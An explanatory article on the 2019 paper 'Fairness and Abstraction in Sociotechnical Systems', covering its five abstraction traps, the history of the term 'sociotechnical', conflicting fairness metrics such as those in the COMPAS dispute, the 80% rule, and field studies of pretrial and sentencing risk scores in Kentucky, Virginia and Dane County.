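# "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems": the five abstraction traps and the spread of "sociotechnical" in AI ethics

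## The paper and the mistake it describes

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) is a ten-page paper about what its five authors saw as a mistake in research on fair machine learning. Machine learning finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. Banks, employers and courts use such predictions when they decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release from jail. Some of the predictions treated racial groups, or men and women, unequally, so computer scientists began building models that would treat them equally. Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi thought that these scientists were wrong to treat fairness as a property of the model. Courts and employers can be fair or unfair, they argued, but a model is only one part of what courts and employers do.

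Selbst is a legal scholar, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian are computer scientists, Vertesi is a sociologist, and boyd (who spells the name without capitals) is a social researcher who founded the Data & Society Research Institute in New York. They presented the paper in Atlanta in January 2019, at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency then called FAT*. The conference had grown out of a workshop series on machine learning, and its organisers announced the first full meeting in 2018 as a place for computer scientists to meet lawyers and social scientists. They renamed it FAccT right after the 2020 meeting. Four of the five authors helped to run the 2019 conference. ACM FAccT lists boyd as a general chair, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian as executive committee members, and Selbst as a programme committee member.

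### Black boxes and fairness metrics

Selbst and colleagues begin with the first day of an introductory computer science course, when students learn about abstraction. To abstract a system is to describe it only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. For example, a programmer who uses a routine that sorts a list of names needs to know that a jumbled list goes in and an alphabetical one comes out, but not how the routine sorts, where the names came from or what anyone will do with the sorted list. The routine is a "black box", and programmers can build very large systems out of such boxes because nobody has to understand all of them at once. Selbst and colleagues call abstraction essential to computer science, but they object to one use of it.

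Developers usually judge a machine-learning model as a black box too. They give it cases for which they already know the answer and count, for instance, how often its prediction is right. Fair-ML is the research field that defines fairness mathematically and builds methods to satisfy those definitions. Its researchers also score the model with a fairness metric, a formula that measures how equally the model treats groups, for example by comparing their error rates. They then look for the most accurate model that meets the metric.

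Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, took their metric from American employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates an "80% rule", under which a hiring process looks suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of another. Feldman and colleagues wrote this as a ratio of two hiring rates and related it to how well sex can be predicted, which a computer can test. Suppose an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, exactly at the 80% threshold. Someone who saw only the hiring decisions and guessed that everyone hired was a man and everyone rejected was a woman would be wrong about 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The average error is 45%, slightly better than a coin toss. If a process breaks the rule, its decisions therefore always allow someone to guess sex better than chance.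 And if nobody can guess sex better than chance from the applicants' other data, no process that uses only those data can break the rule. Feldman and colleagues therefore alter the other data until they no longer predict sex, leave the record of who succeeded unchanged, and let the user train any learning algorithm on the result.

Four years later, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) expressed the whole task in one line: minimise err(h) subject to Mμ(h) ≤ c. Here h is a classifier, a model that outputs yes or no, and err(h) is the share of cases it gets wrong. μ(h) is a list of rates, such as the share of each racial group that h approves for a loan. M selects the rates to compare, and c sets how large a gap the user will tolerate. Different choices give different definitions of fairness. "Demographic parity" requires the same approval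 rate in every group. "Equalized odds" requires approval rates to be equal across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default.

To solve the problem, Agarwal and colleagues run an ordinary learning algorithm repeatedly. After each round, they measure how far the new classifier breaks the constraints, adjust the penalties for yes and no predictions in each group, and run the algorithm again. The final model picks one of the resulting classifiers at random for each case. The learning algorithm needs no information about the definition of fairness or who belongs to which group, so a user can swap in another. Selbst and colleagues single out the method as an example of abstract design and describe it as a "fair wrapper" that goes around any classifier.

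Each training example that goes into the wrapper has three parts: facts about a person, the person's group, and the outcome to predict. In the loan example, these would be income and payment history, race, and whether the person defaulted. The data don't include what a loan officer does with the prediction or what happens to people the bank turns away. Even the disagreements within fair-ML stayed inside these limits. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, objected to methods that repair the data beforehand because the resulting classifiers still did badly on the metrics.

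### The abstraction error

Selbst and colleagues object to the limits themselves. They point out that a measure of performance describes a whole system, while a technical tool is a subsystem. The tool does one job within a larger arrangement of people, rules and machines that produces a decision about somebody. Fairness and justice are properties of that larger arrangement, meaning social and legal systems such as employment or criminal justice. Anyone who measures the tool alone and calls it fair is therefore applying the word to the wrong object. Philosophers call this kind of mistake a category error, like asking what colour the number seven is. Selbst and colleagues call their version an "abstraction error" because it comes from drawing the black box around the tool and leaving out the people and institutions.

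The paper's main example is pretrial risk assessment. After an arrest, a judge has to decide whether to release the defendant until trial, set bail or order detention. A risk assessment tool uses facts about the defendant to produce a score that predicts whether this person will miss a court date or, in some versions, commit another crime before trial. The data usually show new arrests rather than new crimes. In most jurisdictions, the judge receives the score as a recommendation. Courts also use risk scores at sentencing and parole hearings, and some form of risk assessment has been part of criminal justice for more than a century.

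Now suppose a developer shows that the tool makes errors at the same rate for Black and white defendants. This result describes only the tool's scores. Selbst and colleagues want to judge the fairness of the outcomes, which are whether defendants go home or stay in jail. Predicting those outcomes from the scores requires knowing a good deal about the judge and the court, and a fairness metric for the tool includes none of that information.

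The argument depends mostly on the claim that fairness belongs to the whole system, which Selbst and colleagues state at the outset more than they argue for. Testing a part separately can still be useful. Engineers test brakes apart from cars, and a score that is much less accurate for one group is a reason to worry about any court that relies on it, whatever else the court does. But the brake test is useful because engineers already know how a brake helps to stop a car. Nobody had comparable knowledge of how a score changes what a court does, or at least it rarely appeared in fair-ML papers. A weaker claim is hard to dispute, namely that we can use a measurement of the tool to judge the fairness of the institution only if we also know how the institution uses the tool. That is enough to make it misleading to label a piece of software "fair" without saying how it is used.

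"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" recommends that researchers expand the box to include some of the people and institutions involved and then ask about fairness again, rather than give up on measuring it. It also calls for more attention to the process of deciding where a technical method belongs, and less to producing finished solutions. Most of the paper covers five forms of the abstraction error: the framing, portability, formalism, ripple effect and solutionism traps.

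### Reform from within

Selbst and colleagues criticize fair-ML from within the field. They describe most individual contributions as excellent on their own terms but criticize the field's general method, "limited as it is by the bounds of our primarily technical worldview". Two of them, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had worked on the data-repair method of Feldman and colleagues, which the 2019 paper cites as an example in its discussion of three of the five traps.

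Selbst and colleagues also had professional ties to some of the people they criticised. In 2017 boyd and Friedler had written a journal editorial, *Social and Technical Trade-Offs in Data Science*, with Solon Barocas and Hanna Wallach. Wallach also co-authored the "fair wrapper", and according to the ACM FAccT programme she chaired the session in Atlanta at which Selbst and colleagues presented their criticism of it. They call their proposal a "constructive reform" of a young field.

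Selbst and colleagues also acknowledge that they were repeating an older criticism. They say that the anthropologists Lucy Suchman and Diana Forsythe, the sociologist Harry Collins, and Phil Agre, who had himself worked in AI, criticised the previous wave of AI research along similar lines in the 1990s. The decade is approximate, since the works they cite run from Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* of 1987 to a collection of Forsythe's essays from 2001. They take from all four the idea that the culture of computer science, including its ideas about what counts as knowledge, kept AI researchers from achieving the social goals they had set themselves. Agre's 1997 essay is perhaps the nearest model, judging by its subtitle, "Lessons learned in trying to reform AI".

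The criticism was not new when the paper appeared in January 2019. Others were making similar criticisms of fair-ML at about the same time, including Chelsea Barabas, Ben Green and Anna Lauren Hoffmann, all of whom Selbst and colleagues cite. The paper added a categorized list of specific errors, written for the people making those errors.

### A word from the coal mines

Selbst and colleagues took the word "sociotechnical" from science and technology studies, a social-science field that studies how technology and society shape each other. They use it for systems that combine technical and social components, and they say that any technology needs both humans and machines to work as intended. The word is about seventy years older than the paper and goes back to the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, whose researchers studied British coal mining after the Second World War.

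The usual story is about miners who resisted new machinery. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf write that a mine owner brought in large machines that should have raised output, but the machines broke up the small teams around which the miners had built their working lives, and discontent and slowdowns cancelled out the gains. In *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) likewise write that the owners of a mine hired the institute to find out why miners were rejecting the new technology.

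Eric Trist, who led the work, remembered it somewhat differently. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that the industry had just been nationalised and that the research money came through a government committee. The archive record in Wellcome Collection's *National Coal Board (NCB)* also traces the project to that committee. The National Coal Board had earlier asked the institute to compare a mine where output and morale were high with a similar one where both were low, but researchers who came in the Board's name were not welcome at the coal face. The idea came from a place where things were going well, although in the pits generally output was failing to keep up with mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20%, and disputes were frequent.

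Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that the men on a new seam, the Haighmoor, had reorganised their own work. Under the usual mechanised system, each man did a single task and supervisors coordinated the work. On the Haighmoor, small groups swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves, as miners had done before mechanisation. Accidents and absences were few and productivity was high. According to Trist, management could have extended the usual system to the new seam with minor modifications. The technology allowed either arrangement, and the choice affected output as well as how the men felt about the job. Trist concluded that one should study a workplace as a "socio-technical system", whose results depend on how well people and equipment fit each other.

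This is a recollection from thirty years later, by a man with a theory to defend. The Haighmoor also had better roof control than older seams, so it can't be compared cleanly with the rest of the pit. Still, his account is a better precedent for the 2019 paper than the story of resistance is. If the same kind of machinery can have good or bad results depending on how people organise the work around it, then nobody can predict the results from the machinery alone. Selbst and colleagues say much the same about risk scores and courts.

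Chen and Metcalf write that the term passed from Tavistock into management studies and research on human-computer interaction, and a little later into science and technology studies, where it generally lost its hyphen. Wiebe Bijker and collaborators used it there in work on how social groups shape technologies. In his history of the bicycle, for instance, Bijker asks why some early designs survived and others died out. The term's meaning also changed. According to *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* (2026), the Tavistock researchers looked for the right fit between two subsystems, whereas later theorists have been more interested in how technology and social structure continually remake each other. The second idea is harder for an engineer to work with, because the setting keeps changing while the engineer designs a tool to fit it.

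Selbst and colleagues work with the later idea, and they cite Bijker but not Trist. They didn't have to introduce the word to their audience, since ACM FAT* was already describing the subject of its 2019 meeting as fairness, accountability and transparency "in socio-technical systems". Attendees had accepted the phrase, but most of the models they were building still covered nothing beyond the prediction.

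## Framing, portability and formalism: what a fair model leaves out

### The framing trap

Research that stops at the prediction falls into what Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap, the failure to model the entire system over which somebody wants to enforce a social criterion such as fairness. A frame is the boundary around what researchers treat as part of the system. In the algorithmic frame, they take the data as given and ask only how well the model predicts outcomes from facts about a person, both in the cases it learned from and in new cases of the same kind. Selbst and colleagues argue that nobody can define fairness in this frame, because the sole aim is to fit the outcomes. The data frame includes the data in the system, so researchers can also ask who belongs to which group, whether the recorded outcomes are biased, and how other choices would change the model. Much of fair-ML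 worked in this frame, including Feldman and colleagues' work on data repair. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the prediction.

The choice of frame matters when a person, rather than the tool, makes the decision. Suppose a pretrial risk assessment flags 300 of 1,000 defendants as high risk in each of two groups. In the data frame, it treats the groups identically. But the judge overrules 40% of the flags in group A and only 20% in group B, and detains only the remaining flagged defendants. That leaves 180 people in jail from group A and 240 from group B, so a defendant in group B is a third more likely to be detained. Testing the tool alone would not reveal this difference.

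Selbst and colleagues consider a developer who guarantees that if a court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. The guarantee depends on judges following the thresholds, and field studies had already found that they often don't. A judge who accepts only some recommendations is in effect using different thresholds, for which the guarantee may be much weaker, or may not hold at all if her overrides favour one group.

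The proposed remedy is "heterogeneous engineering", the sociologist John Law's term for working on the human and technical parts of a system together. To make calls, a mobile phone needs a network operator, a regulator and standards bodies as well as a battery and a charger. Modelling everything would throw away the benefits of abstraction, so Selbst and colleagues ask only that engineers include at least one technical and one social element inside the boundary and state clearly what it includes. For a risk assessment, this could mean modelling the score together with the judge's response and applying the fairness metric to the decision to detain or release.

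Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, had already built a small model of this kind. Under her hypothetical rule, everyone with a high-risk score gets the highest penalty and everyone else gets the lowest. The average difference in penalty between two groups is then the gap between the highest and lowest penalties, multiplied by the difference in how often the tool labels each group high risk. This meets the minimum requirement of connecting a technical element to a social one. However, her judge always follows the score, so the model leaves out the departures from the score that broke the guarantee.

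The social element may also be someone much further from the model than a judge. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American lenders test for discrimination. Many lenders look for a less discriminatory model when the first one does badly on their tests, but the fair lending team only gives advice, and executives can keep the original if they decide the alternative costs too much. Some modelling teams rejected any alternative that predicted even slightly less well. A researcher who examined only the alternative would think the lender had solved its problem, even if the lender never used that model.

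### The portability trap

A tool that avoids the framing trap by accounting for the judges of one county suits that county, but programmers learn early to admire code that works anywhere. Selbst and colleagues define the portability trap as failing to understand that a technical solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. This can happen when a court's tool is reused in a neighbouring court as well as in a bank.

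Reuse is especially tempting in machine learning because the field groups problems by the form of their answer. Whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether an applicant will be a bad employee are all yes-or-no predictions, or "binary classification", so a better method for one looks like a better method for all. The "fair wrapper" of Agarwal and colleagues makes fairness reusable too, because its mathematics is the same whether the outcome is a loan default or a new arrest. But a borrower wrongly flagged as a risk is refused a loan, whereas a defendant wrongly flagged can spend weeks in jail.

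Researchers have methods, called domain adaptation, for adjusting a model to new data. If defendants in a new county are younger, or miss fewer court dates than defendants with the same criminal record elsewhere, domain adaptation can adjust the model to the new pattern. Selbst and colleagues object that it treats a change of setting as only a change in how often facts and outcomes occur together. Those frequencies don't show whether judges have to follow the score or what happens to the people it flags.

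Differences in data alone can make a fair model unfair in a new setting. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) sets out demanding conditions under which a fairness metric stays the same when a model is moved. The gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions stays the same if each group has the same mix of data in both places. For the gap in error rates, the mix has to match separately among the people in each group who have the predicted outcome and among those who don't. In *Context matters for fairness*, Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022) used American census data and found that accuracy and fairness both changed markedly when a model was moved from one state to another. Models with fairness corrections had the same problem, and the effect of the corrections varied by state and by group. Both works support only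 part of the argument, because they measure differences in data and not differences in how, for example, judges in two counties with matching data might use a model.

Selbst and colleagues turn to the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied generators and light bulbs that French engineers had developed for West Africa. As they retell the case, the engineers had allowed for different electrical standards, but not for how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity, and the equipment failed. The engineers had built in what Akrich calls a "script", a pattern of use that works only in a suitable setting. A fair-ML tool also has a script. Its designers might assume, for instance, that a judge reads the score before deciding and that a high score leads to detention.

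Selbst and colleagues conclude that moving a tool to a new context will always disrupt the outcome its designers wanted. One failed project can't establish "always", and the conditions for medical models show that a metric can survive some moves. The rule that whoever moves a tool has to check it again is easier to defend. Their practical advice requires little more than this. They want researchers to describe their code's intended uses and limits, avoid labeling it "fair", and assume that any ready-made algorithm may need changes or may not work at all.

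Later research suggests that many users wouldn't make those changes unprompted. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) gave 11 practitioners data from Portuguese secondary schools and asked them to build a model to help teachers allocate tutoring. The participants then tried two free toolkits, IBM's AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. (Miroslav Dudík and Hanna Wallach co-wrote both the "fair wrapper" paper and the report on Fairlearn.) Five of the seven participants who had set out to predict a number switched to predicting a category once they saw that the toolkits handled categories better. Most participants copied code straight from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason about what the choice of metric might imply.

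The participants were new to the toolkits and had about half an hour to explore them, which may have encouraged shortcuts. But several said they would do the same at work, and in an accompanying survey 14 of 24 respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) describes interviews with 33 practitioners in ten teams, who had more time but still found it difficult to choose an appropriate metric.

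### The formalism trap: metrics that conflict

Choosing a fairness metric is difficult partly because the metrics can contradict each other. This difficulty is one half of the formalism trap, which Selbst and colleagues define as a failure to account for the full meaning of social concepts such as fairness. They say mathematics can't resolve what such concepts mean.

The best-known conflict concerns COMPAS, a risk score made by the company Northpointe. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. According to *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022), the journalists found that among defendants with no new arrest in the two years after their assessment, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have had a high-risk score. Northpointe answered that this was the wrong comparison. It said that Black and white defendants with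 high-risk scores reoffended at about the same rate, so the score meant the same thing for both groups.

Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova showed why with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. ProPublica compared false positive rates, and Northpointe compared positive predictive values.

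Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 30% in the other. These figures determine how many people in each group the tool classifies correctly and incorrectly.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a flag (60%) | 300 | 180 |
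| Everyone with a flag | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group. Anyone who equalises the false positive rates has to let the positive predictive value or the false negative rate differ. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proves a companion result for risk scores, with perfect prediction and equal base rates as the only exceptions.

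No software can satisfy fairness definitions that contradict each other, and Agarwal and colleagues note that their guarantees become vacuous if a user asks for such a combination. Their wrapper also can't express equal predictive values, which Northpointe relied on, so people can settle part of the dispute by choosing a tool before they have discussed it.

Selbst and colleagues think the choice of fairness measure has to depend on the social context. If software wrongly rejects a job applicant's résumé, the applicant loses the chance at the job, whereas wrongly passing one gives the employer a little extra work. In court, a false positive can keep someone locked up, which is a reason to care most about equal false positive rates. Under Chouldechova's penalty rule, with 12 months between the minimum and maximum penalty, people in the example who won't reoffend would serve on average about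 2.7 months more if they belonged to the first group.

Green argues that the dilemma looks inescapable only because researchers study the decision in isolation. He would reduce both the social inequalities that produce different base rates and the harm that follows from an unfavourable judgment. Halving the range of penalties in Chouldechova's rule, for example, would halve the difference in average penalty between the groups. The identity would still hold, but the unequal error rates would do less harm. A court deciding bail tomorrow can't wait for equal base rates, but it may be able to make the consequences of a high score less severe.

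The base rates also need care, because the Broward County data record arrests rather than crimes. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, point out that if police watch one group more closely, its arrest rate isn't comparable with that of other groups. Any error rates calculated from those arrests will then be biased, so even an agreed metric could give the wrong answer.

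### The formalism trap: what the 80% rule leaves out

The other half of the formalism trap is the possibility that no metric validly describes fairness. Selbst and colleagues say that fairness can depend on procedure and context, and that people can legitimately contest its meaning. The 80% rule for hiring, which Feldman and colleagues turned into a metric, is a useful test of this claim because it already looks so much like a formula.

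Discrimination law is largely about how someone reached a decision. Firing a worker because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. Disparate impact law covers practices that look neutral but fall harder on one group. Selbst and colleagues describe the 80% rule, which compares two groups' hiring rates, as only the first step in a disparate impact case. The employer can then argue that its hiring test is related to the job and necessary for the business. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. A ratio of hiring rates doesn't capture the employer's reasons, its justification for the test or the alternatives it refused.

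*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the rule an even smaller role. It argues that breaking the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts put more weight on whether chance could explain the gap. Suppose a small firm hires five of ten men and three of ten women. The women's hiring rate is 60% of the men's, which breaks the rule, but chance could easily produce such a gap. If a large firm hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 84%, which satisfies the rule even though chance almost certainly can't explain the gap.

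Even the arithmetic of fairness depends on context. Watkins and colleagues ask whether a claim that too few women work as firefighters in Brooklyn should rest on a comparison with the women of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Courts decide such questions on the facts of each case. Selbst and colleagues, citing the philosopher Deborah Hellman, add that people draw distinctions all the time and that we can tell which ones are wrongful only from their cultural context.

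Legal rules on fairness can be unsettled, as they are in lending. In interviews, Black and colleagues found that regulators had never told American lenders exactly how to test for disparate impact. Some lenders compare approval rates between groups. One compared the model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and regarded the model as low risk if it didn't make the historical disparity worse. The same model could pass one test and fail the other. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, removed liability for disparate impact from its regulation on equal credit opportunity, although courts have consistently found that the underlying statute prohibits disparate impact. A lender that builds one definition of fairness into its software is taking a side in this dispute, whether it means to or not.

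Selbst and colleagues use the concept of "closure", from Wiebe Bijker and the sociologist Trevor Pinch, to explain why a formula for fairness might be accepted despite its limits. Closure is the point at which the groups involved treat a design problem as solved, whether or not it is. Sometimes a group reaches closure by redefining the problem to fit a solution it already has. If computer scientists agree that mathematics can define fairness, they may start to assume that any system with a built-in fairness metric is fair. The defendants and job applicants whom the system scores have little say in that agreement.

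Something like this has happened to the 80% rule. Watkins and colleagues found that popular toolkits had adopted the ratio under the name "disparate impact", which is the name of the whole legal doctrine. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) write in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that some practitioners enforce the 80% threshold strictly without considering other aspects of discrimination. Selbst and colleagues want researchers to keep the definition open for longer and to involve people usually absent from the discussion. They also suggest giving defence lawyers a formal opportunity to challenge a risk score before the judge.

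### The case for formal models

Abebe and colleagues accept much of this criticism and reject the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself, but they see a use for the rigidity that critics dislike. Officials often work under vague standards, such as acting in "the best interests of the child", which can hide important choices from outside scrutiny. Someone who builds a model has to write those choices down, so others have something specific to dispute.

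Their main example is the word "risk" in pretrial risk assessment. The legal question at a bail hearing is whether a defendant will flee or violently harm someone. Many tools instead predict any missed appointment, including one missed because the bus didn't come. This mismatch is easier to see and challenge once a developer has had to specify the outcome. Formal work can also expose disagreement about what a seemingly shared goal means. For example, a subsidy to protect households from financial shocks could reasonably aim to minimise either the expected number that get into trouble or the danger to the worst-off household. In some cases, these two aims rank the same households in exactly opposite order for the subsidy.

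Abebe and colleagues also argue that formal work can show what technology is unable to do. Their example is the proof that fairness metrics conflict, which two of them, Kleinberg and Raghavan, helped to produce. The proof covers every possible way of assigning risk estimates, including human judgment, which a study of one faulty product could not do. Selbst and colleagues also rely on it. They cite Chouldechova and the proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan when they write that mathematics can't choose between the definitions of fairness. Chouldechova had written in 2017 that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

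This is a good defence of formal models as a way to find out what people disagree about. It is less reassuring about what happens once the disagreements are known. Abebe and colleagues concede that developers may make the choices in private, and that they tend to measure whatever the available data contain. Research on standardised tests is also a discouraging precedent. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) recall in *Fair Enough?* that researchers in that field had already found several incompatible measures of fairness by the mid-1970s. Most of that research had stopped by the end of the decade, probably in part because nobody could agree on the ethical and legal principles that should decide between the measures.

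## Ripple effects and solutionism: what happens when the tool is used

### The ripple effect trap

Even if a court agrees on a fairness metric and a developer builds a risk score that meets it, the people in the court may behave differently once they have the score. Selbst and colleagues define the ripple effect trap as a failure to understand how inserting a technology into an existing social system changes that system's behaviour and values. For example, a judge deciding on release might already get advice from a probation officer who has observed the defendant. If she is also given a risk score, she might defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it.

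Selbst and colleagues expect four kinds of change. In one, groups use a new technology to defend or extend their power, which the computer scientist Rob Kling called "reinforcement politics". The sociologist Steve Barley observed this when two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians, already in a power struggle, began to argue over who could manage the machine and interpret its results. A risk score could start similar arguments between judges, clerks and technical experts.

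Another change is reactivity, where people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. The COMPAS risk score relied partly on a questionnaire that asked defendants such things as how many of their friends had been arrested. Defendants can easily guess which answers look bad, and if they lie, a model designed for honest answers will score them inaccurately.

Fairness corrections can create new incentives. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, describe a test on admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. The algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender, so it favoured subfields that more women had chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction. Women who applied in male-dominated subfields such as machine learning were worse off. Applicants who knew this would have a reason to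 choose subfields where women were already well represented.

Selbst and colleagues also worry that a measurable goal will crowd out other goals. They list seven reasons for punishing someone, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A risk score at sentencing informs only one, keeping dangerous people locked up, and judges may come to give that reason more weight. Finally, people with different aims may take over the tool. A county might adopt a risk score to release more defendants, then elect a government that uses the same score to keep them in jail.

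### Risk scores in real courts

Selbst and colleagues suspected that judges would use a score differently once they had seen it many times. They cited Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which covers more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Stevenson found that judges significantly changed how they set bail, but that pretrial release increased only slightly and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. She found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different regional trends.

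Virginia introduced a risk score for nonviolent felonies statewide in 2002. Legislators wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so officials set a cutoff to identify the 25% with the lowest risk. If a defendant scored below it, the judge saw a recommendation for an alternative punishment. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were otherwise very similar. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges clearly paid attention to the recommendations, but they diverted fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion.

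To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes over time among defendants eligible for the score with changes among those who weren't. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, while judges shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high scores. If the scores helped judges assess risk more accurately, this shift should have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less as time went on.

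Stevenson and Doleac explain the disappointing result partly by age. Young defendants get high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Judges moved somewhat towards sentencing by risk but mostly kept their leniency towards the young.

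Racial disparities did not detectably change across the state, though the estimates can't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants relative to white ones. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

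Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet average sentences for rape fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political cover for shorter sentences. In interviews, many judges said that they faced worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffended than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. This explanation is a guess, but the fall in sentences would have been hard to predict from the tool's design.

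The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), likewise finds no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a more favourable analysis of over 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which the recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, although racial bias persisted. These gains are compatible with no overall change in incarceration, because people with high scores got longer sentences. The findings on reoffending are harder to reconcile, since the Tulane researchers found that people were less likely to return to jail when judges followed the advice. Statewide averages also hide large differences between judges, whose use of the score was "highly variable" according to *Judging Risk*, a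 study of Virginia sentencing data.

The strongest design comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran the first randomised trial of a modern risk score in a working court. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Prosecutors couldn't see the case numbers in advance, so they couldn't steer cases into either group.

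The first analysis covered 1,891 cases. The judge released 705 of 943 defendants without the PSA and 705 of 948 with it on a "signature bond", a written promise to return to court. The rest in both groups had to deposit cash. The kinds of people released differed slightly between the groups. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and about 75% when the judge had.

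The PSA may also have widened the gap between men and women, even though gender isn't one of its inputs. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 79% of women were released on a signature bond without the PSA and 84% with it. For men, the shares were 74% and 72%. Imai and colleagues call the evidence on gender only suggestive, and they found little effect on racial differences.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the PSA made the judge more accurate. The judge can err by demanding cash from someone who would have caused no trouble without it, or by releasing someone who then causes trouble. Nobody can observe the first mistake directly. But random assignment gives both groups about the same share of people who would cause no trouble if released, so if the judge releases more of them in one group, the judge must have wrongly demanded cash from fewer people in that group. The researchers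 found no significant difference in accuracy. Following the PSA in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made on missed court dates and violent crime, and would have tended to require cash unnecessarily from more people.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also describes the trial's overall effect as negligible, with more lenient decisions for women. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the original analysis covers only one judge, which is an important limit. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah.

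The early Dane County analyses also counted only each person's first case. A judge's decision can affect whether someone is arrested again and comes back to court, where the score may influence another decision. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) developed a method for estimating effects over several arrests, including how earlier decisions affect who returns.

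The court studies support the broad claim that a score's effects depend on how people respond to it, and that the response can change over time. They are weaker evidence for the four specific changes. Virginia's judges shifted only partly towards the measured goal, and none of the studies tested for power struggles or for a later government with different aims. Defendants can't game the PSA by lying on a questionnaire, because it doesn't rely on one. In Dane County, the ripple effects were small. The broad claim is also hard to test, because almost any result fits it if judges may either defer to a score or resist it. The ripple effect trap is therefore more useful as a reason to run a trial than as a prediction of the result.

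### Performative prediction

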